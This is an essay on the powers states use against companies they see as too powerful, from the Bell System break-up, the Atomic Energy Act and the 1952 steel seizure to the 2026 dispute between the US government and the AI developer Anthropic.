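# How states act against companies they consider too powerful, and what that suggests for leading AI developers

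## The powers a state has over a company it considers too strong

Governments have long intervened in private companies that they regard as too powerful. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, and in 2020 China stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares. In 2026 the US government designated Anthropic, one of its own suppliers, a risk to national security, and placed an export control on two of the company's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is one of a handful of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The earlier interventions offer some evidence of how states may treat these developers, but they differ a good deal in motive and legal basis. A comparison has to start with what a government means when it calls a company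 too powerful.

### Three worries behind the phrase

One meaning of "too strong" is power over a market, the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals without losing customers. Antitrust, which Europeans call competition law, is the law against monopoly and its abuse, and it deals only with this kind of power. It does not make size an offence. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, the US government must show that a company has monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by selling a better product. EU law likewise prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one.

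A company may also be strong enough to refuse the state or outbid it. It can turn down a contract, attach conditions to one, or hire the researchers and buy the computer chips that a public agency would need. In ordinary times this is legal, since suppliers are free to choose their customers. It troubles governments when they have no equal substitute, because a refusal then limits what an army or an intelligence service can do.

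The remaining worry is that a company has a capability that could do great harm in the wrong hands or give one country an advantage over others. The company's size hardly matters, so even a small laboratory raises this worry if it holds a lethal pathogen. In AI, the capability lies mostly in the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Antitrust is a poor tool here because if a court split a frontier developer in two, the capability would survive and both companies might hold it.

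People who favour state control also give other reasons. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes such control, lists safety, security, job protection and the sharing of wealth, and notes that similar calls have followed every major technological revolution. The concerns about jobs and wealth are serious, but they would arise just the same if a hundred small firms built AI.

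### Where frontier developers stood in late 2026

Of the three worries, dangerous capability has the strongest evidence. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when, and they are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" encryption standards. For a time, two private companies had knowledge about the security of other people's communications that governments normally expect their own intelligence agencies to find first. Neither company mentioned any legal duty to report it.

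The finding followed related developments at Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's Mythos Preview model helped to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first restrict the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

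Both companies also hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a debate among staff over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government that checks only the products on sale will miss models like these. So far the companies hold most of the release authority, meaning the power to decide whether, when and to whom an AI model is made available. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which gives states a reason to take an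 interest in laboratories as well as products.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Nolan recounted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). By June the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) quoted the department's promise that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which amounts to admitting that it had depended on one. But a supplier that a customer can largely replace within months has limited power to refuse that customer's demands.

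Frontier developers can outbid public agencies. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). By comparison, NASA's annual budget is roughly $25 billion.

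The same accounts are weak evidence of market power. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Companies with a secure monopoly rarely need to cut prices. Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion over the same three months. Google competes with both companies. American regulators have nonetheless examined Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia over competition in AI. They have some reason to keep looking, since few newcomers could match the spending commitments.

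### The instruments, from least control to most

A state can choose among at least eight kinds of measure, listed below by how much control each takes from the company's owners and managers. Ranking them by financial cost would give a different order, because a blacklisted supplier can lose more money than a company with a state representative on its board.

**Disclosure duties** require a company to tell the state or the public what it is doing, but leave the decisions to the company. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Securities law has a similar effect on companies that want to sell shares to the public, which is why Anthropic published the accounts cited above.

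**Purchasing and blacklisting** are powers a state has as a customer. An agency can write conditions into its contracts or stop buying from a supplier. It can also blacklist the supplier, which can push the agency's other contractors to drop it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government systems.

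**Export controls** let a government forbid the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners without a licence. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so the controls can restrict what a company shares with its own foreign staff. In June 2026 an export-control order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

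**Conduct remedies** require or forbid certain behavior without breaking up the company. They usually come at the end of an antitrust case, often through a consent decree, which is a court-enforced settlement with the government. Someone then has to check for years that the company complies. Microsoft's 2002 decree, for example, required it to show rival software makers the technical interfaces that its own programs used.

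**Structural remedies** change what a company owns, through a break-up or a forced sale. The Bell decree, which took effect in 1984, separated the local telephone companies from the long-distance business. Such an order needs less supervision afterwards than rules on how a company behaves, but it is hard to reverse, and judges want strong grounds for it. Under antitrust law it also requires a proven violation or a settlement, so it is hard to use against a company that has only refused a request from the army.

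**Golden shares and equity stakes** make the state a part-owner of the company. A golden share is a small or symbolic shareholding that gives the state a veto, a board seat or other special rights. An ordinary equity stake brings a share of the profits but no special rights unless the state negotiates them, so a one percent golden share can give the state more control than a ten percent ordinary stake. In 2021 a state-backed Chinese fund bought one percent of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a seat on its board. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about ten percent in the chipmaker Intel without getting a board seat.

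Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warned that an equity stake in an AI company may also make a government less willing to investigate it, enforce liability rules or break it up. He proposed holding the stake passively in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with limited or no voting rights. Such a stake would take less control from a company than many conduct remedies do. Equity stakes rank this high in the order only because states can attach rights to them.

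**Temporary control** lets the state direct a company for a limited time, usually in an emergency, while the owners keep their shares. The state may install managers or require its approval for important decisions. President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure within two months. In 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia.

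**Nationalization** is the transfer of a private company or industry into state ownership. It can cover one firm or a whole technology. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, Congress gave the federal government ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. An AI company would be harder to nationalize than a mine or a power station because much of its value lies in the skill of researchers, who can resign.

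Soft nationalization means growing state control over a company's decisions while the company stays privately owned. Governments gain this control by combining the measures above, sometimes without planning to, since no statute creates such a power. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on state contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes as steps towards nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI "has already begun". His list is broad enough to include most defence contractors. A narrower test is whether the state or the company makes the important decisions, such as whom the company serves and which models it releases. In late 2026 Anthropic was still fighting the Department of War in court, which a company under state control could hardly do, but the June export order had overridden its decision to release two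 of its models.

Investors have begun to treat such measures as a business risk. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). Nolan's account of the prospectus lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

### How the United States, the European Union and China differ

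American officials need a legal basis for each step, and a company can challenge them before judges the government cannot dismiss. The outcome is often uncertain. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against the company. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

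The Fifth Amendment also protects owners in the United States. If the government takes private property for public use, it must pay just compensation, which courts normally set at market value. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, this would probably be hundreds of billions of dollars. When a regulation only lowers a company's value, courts decide whether it counts as a taking by weighing the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. A US government that wants control of a company therefore has a strong financial reason to seek it without owning the company.

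In the European Union, the European Commission enforces competition law and can fine a company up to ten percent of its worldwide turnover, subject to review by the EU courts. Member states keep the main responsibility for security and hold the powers to take control of a company. They can nationalize companies because the EU treaties leave the system of property ownership to each state. Golden shares, which give a government special rights in a company, are harder to defend because the treaties protect the free movement of capital. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down many such rights that could deter investors from other countries, accepting them only where a government could show that they met a real public need and were proportionate. Rules on state aid also limit the terms on which a government may put money into a company. Most frontier developers have their headquarters outside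 the Union, so its strongest power over them is to set conditions for selling there.

Chinese law contains many of the same instruments, including an antitrust statute and a constitutional promise of compensation for expropriated property, but it lacks an outside check of comparable strength. The Communist Party supervises both the regulators and the courts, and has its own committees inside many private companies. A company can sue an agency over a specific decision, but judges do not review the Party's instructions, and large technology companies have almost always complied without going to court. When the antitrust regulator fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, the company publicly accepted the penalty and did not appeal. Chinese officials can also achieve a lot with the mildest measures, such as summoning executives to a meeting and telling them what to correct,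 because the executives know that stronger measures are available and that a court is unlikely to block them.

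## The Bell telephone monopoly: a wartime takeover, a patent decree and a break-up, 1913 to 1984

For most of the twentieth century the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) dominated the telephone business in the United States. It owned most local telephone companies, the long-distance lines that joined them, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs, which together were called the Bell System. The federal government intervened four times between 1913 and 1984. In 1918 its stated reason was the safety of wartime communications. The other three times the reason was monopoly, and in the last two the Defense Department worked to prevent the company's break-up.

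### A promise by letter, 1913

AT&T first faced serious competition in 1894, after its main patents expired. Independent companies started in small towns that AT&T had neglected, then moved into its cities. Prices fell, the number of telephones grew by about 20 percent a year instead of 6, and by 1907 AT&T's share of the market had fallen to about half. As Janson and Yoo recount in *The Wires Go to War* (2013), J. P. Morgan's banking group then took control and installed Theodore Vail as president. Vail began buying the independents instead of trying to outbuild them.

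The independents complained, but for some years the Justice Department treated each purchase as a separate local event. In December 1913 it reached a settlement, the Kingsbury Commitment, with AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury. AT&T promised to let independents connect to its long-distance lines, sell its stake of about 30 percent in the dominant telegraph company, Western Union, and stop buying direct competitors. Accounts differ on how firm the last promise was. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, it applied only when the federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, objected to a purchase.

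Woodrow Wilson told his attorney general it was "very gratifying" that AT&T had made the commitment voluntarily (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913). AT&T kept everything it had already bought. Because the commitment was a letter and not a court order, the Justice Department could loosen it without asking a judge. In 1914 the attorney general accepted mergers between competing local exchanges. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephone lines to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*.

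Many historians therefore regard the commitment as ineffective. Janson and Yoo think it slowed AT&T's purchases more than its critics acknowledge, and they put much of the blame for the monopoly's return on what the government did five years later.

### The Post Office takes the wires, 1918 to 1919

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had argued since 1913 that the Post Office should own the telephone and telegraph lines. Britain had nationalized its telephones in 1911, and by 1913 the United States was the only major country with a private system. Wilson did not press the idea until the war. In June 1918, with telegraph operators threatening to strike, Burleson told Congress that private control left military communications open to spies and stoppages. Wilson endorsed a temporary takeover, and the House approved it by 222 votes to 4.

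The law let the president take over the wires if he thought it necessary for national security or defense, but only until a peace treaty was ratified. Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. The union called off its strike in early July, but Wilson signed the law on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered the companies' staff to carry on as before. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. AT&T's owners gave up control over prices and strategy. In return, Burleson approved a generous contract under which the government would cover taxes, maintain the property, keep up the dividend of eight dollars a share and bear any loss.

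Burleson and Vail also both wanted a single national system. Burleson ordered competing companies to draw up merger plans. He put Kingsbury, whose letter had promised to stop buying competitors, on the committee that negotiated the mergers, and he approved 34 consolidations. Janson and Yoo conclude that Burleson, more than Vail, drove the return to monopoly.

Telephone rates rose under government control, although supporters of public ownership had promised lower rates because the state would not need a profit. In August 1918 Burleson introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, which he cut to $3.50 after the armistice. Long-distance rates went up by 20 percent in January 1919, and he approved increases in local rates that March. Together the increases came to about $50 million. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid just over $13 million to cover the losses,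 even after AT&T had forgiven $4 million of what it was due.

State control did not necessarily make telephones more expensive. AT&T's payroll grew from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled by 1917. Kingsbury told Congress that the government lost money because it could not raise rates as fast as costs were rising, and that AT&T would have sought increases too. But the government took the blame for the increases. Ten states won injunctions against some of them, until the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one in June 1919 that the war power covered even local telephone rates.

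Congress ended the takeover. The armistice had removed its justification, and few of the people affected still wanted it. State regulators had lost their power over rates. The unions had found the government harder to work for than the companies, because Burleson held that nobody could lawfully strike against it. The congressman who had sponsored the takeover law apologized for it. AT&T, which had been too uncertain or cautious to fight the takeover in 1918, asked for its property back in May 1919.

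Buying the system outright would also have been expensive. A memorandum in Wilson's papers, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, valued Bell's physical property at about $1.2 billion and said the public saw the cost of purchase as the main obstacle to keeping the system in government hands. The government would have had to keep spending after the purchase, because each new telephone needed about $150 of investment and AT&T installed 168,000 of them in the first three months of 1919.

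The companies regained control at midnight on July 31, 1919. AT&T emerged with higher, more uniform rates and fewer rivals. Burleson's last recommendation had been to let telephone companies merge with the regulator's approval, and in 1921 Congress exempted such mergers from antitrust law.

### The Defense Department and the 1956 decree

By the middle of the 1950s the Bell System controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90 percent of the equipment market. A rival could design a better telephone and have almost nobody to sell it to. Economists call this foreclosure, which means that a company uses its hold on one stage of a business to shut competitors out of another.

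The Justice Department sued in January 1949, asking a court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable prices. According to the Federal Judicial Center's history of the litigation, AT&T's standing defence was that high long-distance charges paid for cheap local service, and that competitors would go after the profitable calls and the subsidy would disappear.

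AT&T also had the support of the Defense Department, which depended on it for military work. During the Second World War, Bell Labs helped develop the Allies' radar and worked on about a thousand military projects. After the war, the Bell System ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, although the state otherwise kept that field largely to itself. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the department intervened in the antitrust lawsuit. In early 1952 it supported AT&T's successful request to freeze the case because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no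 real injury". In June 1954 AT&T sent a list whose only major item was patent licensing, and in December 1955 the Justice Department agreed to settle on roughly those lines.

The consent decree of January 24, 1956, required AT&T to license all its existing patents royalty-free to any applicant except three large electrical companies that already exchanged patents with it. Patents issued later would carry a reasonable royalty. The decree also barred the Bell System from any business other than telecommunications, but it let AT&T keep Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary.

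The first part of the decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired patents in the United States. AT&T had usually charged licensees between 1 and 6 percent of their net sales, and applicants had to negotiate. After the decree, they could use the patents for free without negotiating. About 58 percent of the patents were mainly used outside telecommunications, because wartime work and basic research had taken Bell Labs into many fields. Under the second part of the decree, a firm using those patents in electronics, for example, would not later face competition from AT&T.

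Antitrust officials called the decree a major victory. In 1959 a House subcommittee that had investigated the negotiations called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left Western Electric as the Bell System's exclusive supplier. Stanley Barnes, who had headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended it, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices.

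AT&T escaped because the armed forces could not do without it and it was willing to work for them. Anthropic was also indispensable to the military for a time, but it refused the military's terms in 2026.

### What the free patents did

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the decree helped other inventors. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited a Bell patent, as a sign that someone had built on it. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents held by others. Each Bell patent's matches came from the same year and technology class and had collected the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

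The two groups followed the same path until 1954. Other companies then cited the Bell patents more often, until the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 in total. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, against about 6 percent for large, old companies. The additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021).

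Nearly all the gain came outside telecommunications. In telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, the researchers found no increase in follow-on invention. They suggest that a free patent was of little use without a customer, because the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) kept this conclusion in the published version.

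Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them. The rise also began in 1955, a year before the decree. The researchers attribute this to AT&T's offer of compulsory licensing in May 1954, so companies could see the change coming. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor, a Bell Labs invention, spread sharply after AT&T began licensing its patents in 1952 and held symposia to teach other engineers. A later cut in royalties had no further effect. Access and instruction seem to have mattered more than price, which fits the finding that the 1956 decree most helped small firms in a weak position to negotiate.

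The remedy would not carry over neatly to AI. Patents are already public, so the decree gave away legal rights without revealing any secrets, whereas an order to share model weights would spread the capability itself.

### The break-up, 1974 to 1984

Competitors kept complaining through the 1960s, and the federal telephone regulator's rules did not resolve their complaints. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It alleged that AT&T had refused to connect rival long-distance companies to its local networks, refused to connect other makers' equipment, and steered its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. AT&T was then the largest private employer in the country, with a million workers.

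The trial opened in 1981 before Judge Harold Greene, and the Defense Department again came to AT&T's aid. Its communications agency produced a study concluding that the country's defence required the Bell System to continue as a regulated monopoly, and AT&T offered the study as evidence against the government. Greene wrote in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981) that agency officials had asked AT&T for help with the study. AT&T's staff attended at least three meetings, delivered a box of materials and were the only outsiders to review the draft. No one at the agency seemed to have the technical skill to check what AT&T supplied. Of the 44 copies of the finished study, 43 went to government agencies and one to the Bell System. The Justice Department, which was conducting the case, received a copy about a week later.

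Greene did not fault AT&T for answering a request, but ruled that the officials' conduct as a whole was not "within the bounds of propriety". He admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. The department had real reasons for wanting a network under one management, but it had no expertise of its own on how that network worked, so it could not easily tell its interests from AT&T's.

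The difference from 1956 was the official in charge. William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration. He had promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs", Time reported in *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with A T & T*. Meanwhile, Congress was considering a communications law that might have been worse for AT&T than Baxter's offer, which helped persuade the company to settle, according to History of Computer Communications. The two sides signed the settlement on January 8, 1982.

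The parties wrote their agreement as a change to the 1956 decree, hence its title, *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982). AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. It kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now enter other businesses, such as computers. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and could not manufacture equipment. The aim was to separate the local wires, which seemed a natural monopoly, from the parts of the business where competition could work.

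Greene still had to decide whether the settlement served the public interest. He received more than six hundred comments on it, as he noted in *United States v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1982), and approved it with changes. The Supreme Court affirmed his judgment in February 1983, with Justice Rehnquist and two colleagues dissenting. Greene then oversaw the decree until Congress replaced it in 1996, so even a structural remedy involved twelve years of court supervision.

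### What the break-up changed

Competition in equipment grew quickly after the break-up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the former Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The number of firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from more than 80 percent to little more than half within about ten years.

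The record on prices is more mixed. After the break-up, long-distance calls became cheaper and local service became more expensive, much as AT&T had predicted. Supporters of the break-up point out that heavy users had been paying too much for decades and that competition pushed carriers to cut their rates. Sceptics note that regulators were moving part of the cost of local lines from long-distance charges to a fixed monthly fee on every subscriber, which offset some of the saving on long-distance calls. Cheaper technology was also cutting costs, so the break-up does not explain all of the fall in long-distance prices.

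To estimate the break-up's effect on research, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in the technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 more, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase. Research spending in the industry also rose, which suggests that firms were inventing more and not just patenting more. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect, of about 15 percent, after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911.

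Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, but it produced about as many top inventions as before. On this reading, the monopoly had held back more invention than it produced.

The break-up may have harmed basic research, which patent counts measure poorly. Before the break-up, Bell Labs could hire physicists and mathematicians without knowing what they would find, because a regulated monopoly could pass the cost on to telephone customers and wait for results. Work of that kind led to the transistor and to information theory, the mathematics of communication. A study that follows patents for eight years after the settlement cannot show whether the country lost the next such discovery. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs with its equipment business, and later owners cut back basic research. The break-up's share of the blame for that decline is uncertain, since the equipment business also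 went through a severe slump after 2000.

The evidence for more invention across the industry is the stronger of the two, though it comes from one company and one decree. Greene's judgment combined the sale of the local companies with the equal-access rule, so nobody can say how well the rule would have worked alone. The separation did not last. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three, one of which had bought AT&T and taken its name.

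## Atomic energy and the steel mills: American nationalization and its legal limits

Wilson's government ran the telephones for a year and then gave them back. Congress went much further with atomic energy. A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, it put the entire technology into public ownership, and for eight years no private company could own a reactor that made electricity.

### What Congress took in 1946

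Lawmakers feared that anyone who could make plutonium could make a bomb, and that other countries would learn how. The U.S. Congress responded with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on August 1. It transferred the work of the army's wartime Manhattan Project to a new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The president appointed the commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. Army and navy officers sat on a liaison committee, and if they objected to a decision on military matters, the head of either service could take the dispute to the president.

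The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. Laboratories could borrow it for research. Miners could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it after it was mined.

Congress made the Commission the exclusive owner of every facility for producing fissionable material, except research installations too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It also revoked patents useful only for weapons or for making the material, and required inventors to report new discoveries of that kind.

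Government information is normally secret only if officials decide to classify it. Under this law, what Congress called "restricted data" was secret from the start unless the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, no matter who had produced the data or where. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". A person who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

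Private companies did much of the work. The Commission could hire them to produce nuclear material in government-owned plants if they accepted frequent inspections, followed its safety rules and kept restricted data from anyone the FBI had not investigated. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. As with the telephones under Burleson, the government owned or controlled the system and left its operation to people with experience.

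The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took very little private property for a nationalization. The government had built the plants during the war, at a cost of about $2 billion, so most of the Act's transfers moved property from one public body to another. Congress promised just compensation to private owners of fissionable material and revoked patents, but there were few of them. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues, who had patented the use of slow neutrons in the 1930s, received about $300,000 in 1953.

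### Why private industry came back in 1954

In 1946 legislators admitted that they could not foresee the civilian effects of atomic energy and that any law would need revision. Within a few years their main reason for secrecy had weakened. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb during and just after the war, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. By 1953 Britain was building a nuclear power station.

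President Eisenhower wanted to offer peaceful nuclear technology to friendly countries, but the 1946 law forbade exchanging industrial information with other nations. American manufacturers and electricity companies wanted to build reactors, and his administration preferred private investment to a public power program. Opponents replied that taxpayers had paid for the research and a few large firms would collect the profits. The House passed the new law by 231 votes to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28.

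In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses. Companies could now own and run reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, and could apply for access to restricted data. The government kept the weapons plants and, until 1964, ownership of the reactor fuel.

Private owners still would not take the whole risk. Insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for each reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public indemnity and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. The industry thus returned to private ownership with public backing for the worst losses.

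### The safety record of the state monopoly

Hanford's factories dissolved spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The process released radioactive iodine-131, which collects in cows' milk and then in the human thyroid. Between 1944 and 1947 the site released roughly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, mostly while the army was still in charge. By comparison, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, released fewer than 20 curies.

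In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies so that the military could test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They did this by processing fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual three months or more. Nobody told the people living downwind, who learned of the experiment in 1986 after local groups and journalists had pressed the Department of Energy to release some 19,000 pages of records. It is less clear how much harm the releases did. A federally funded study of 3,440 people who had lived nearby as children found in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses had no more thyroid disease than the rest, though estimating doses half a century later involves a good deal of guesswork.

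The waste tanks were a slower problem. In 1973, one Hanford tank leaked about 115,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid over roughly seven weeks before its operators noticed.

At Rocky Flats, near Denver, Dow Chemical made plutonium parts for bombs under contract to the Commission. A fire in 1957 burned through the filters that were supposed to trap plutonium, and another in May 1969 caused enough damage to make the news. Edward Martell, a chemist who worked elsewhere in Colorado, then tested soil outside the fence and in 1970 reported plutonium in it. The main source was drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years. Martell, an outsider, was able to find the contamination because he didn't need anyone's permission to collect samples there. Only employees of the Commission or its contractor had the relevant facts about what happened inside the fence.

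Secrecy does not fully explain why the plants hid pollution, since chemical companies with no military secrets also hid theirs in those decades. But neighbours of an ordinary factory could sue it or ask a state inspector to visit, and those steps accomplished little against a plant that operated under federal security rules.

After 1954 the Commission also had two conflicting jobs, to encourage a nuclear power industry and to license and police it. A 1957 study for the Commission estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. When an update in the mid-1960s produced worse figures, the Commission withheld it until 1973. By then some of its engineers were publicly disputing its assurances about emergency cooling systems.

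Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while a separate agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, inherited research, promotion and the weapons plants. The new regulator supervised commercial reactors but not Hanford or Rocky Flats, where the agency that needed the plutonium still judged whether producing it was safe. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, then run by the contractor Rockwell, which pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

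The government's atomic monopoly did better against the danger that led Congress to create it than against contamination. No private group has built a bomb, but the record on contamination is poor, and government-owned plants were the last to get an outside inspector.

### The steel seizure of 1952

All of this rested on an act of Congress, but Truman tried to take over an industry without one. In 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9. The companies would not accept the wage increase that a federal board had recommended unless the government let them raise prices. On the evening of April 8, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf.

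Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let him seek a court order sending strikers back to work for eighty days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that it had a reputation as anti-labour. The union had already postponed its strike for more than eighty days at his request.

The companies went to court at once. Holmes Baldridge, an assistant attorney general, relied on no statute. He told the trial judge, David Pine, that the president had inherent power to act in an emergency and that courts could not control how he used it, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The argument considerably damaged the government's case, and Pine ruled against the seizure on April 29.

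The Supreme Court agreed with Pine on June 2, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. Being commander in chief did not allow a president to take private property at home to keep a factory open. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Truman had only kept steel flowing until Congress could decide. He pointed out that Truman had reported to Congress and offered to obey whatever it chose. Truman gave the mills back on the day of the ruling. The workers then struck for 53 days and settled on essentially the terms the union had sought before the seizure.

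The other five justices in the majority each wrote an opinion too, and judges today rely most on Robert Jackson's. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended an earlier seizure, of an aircraft factory in 1941. In his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Jackson drew on that experience, writing that broad and undefined presidential powers "hold both practical advantages and grave dangers". He sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

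- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes his own powers and everything Congress can delegate.
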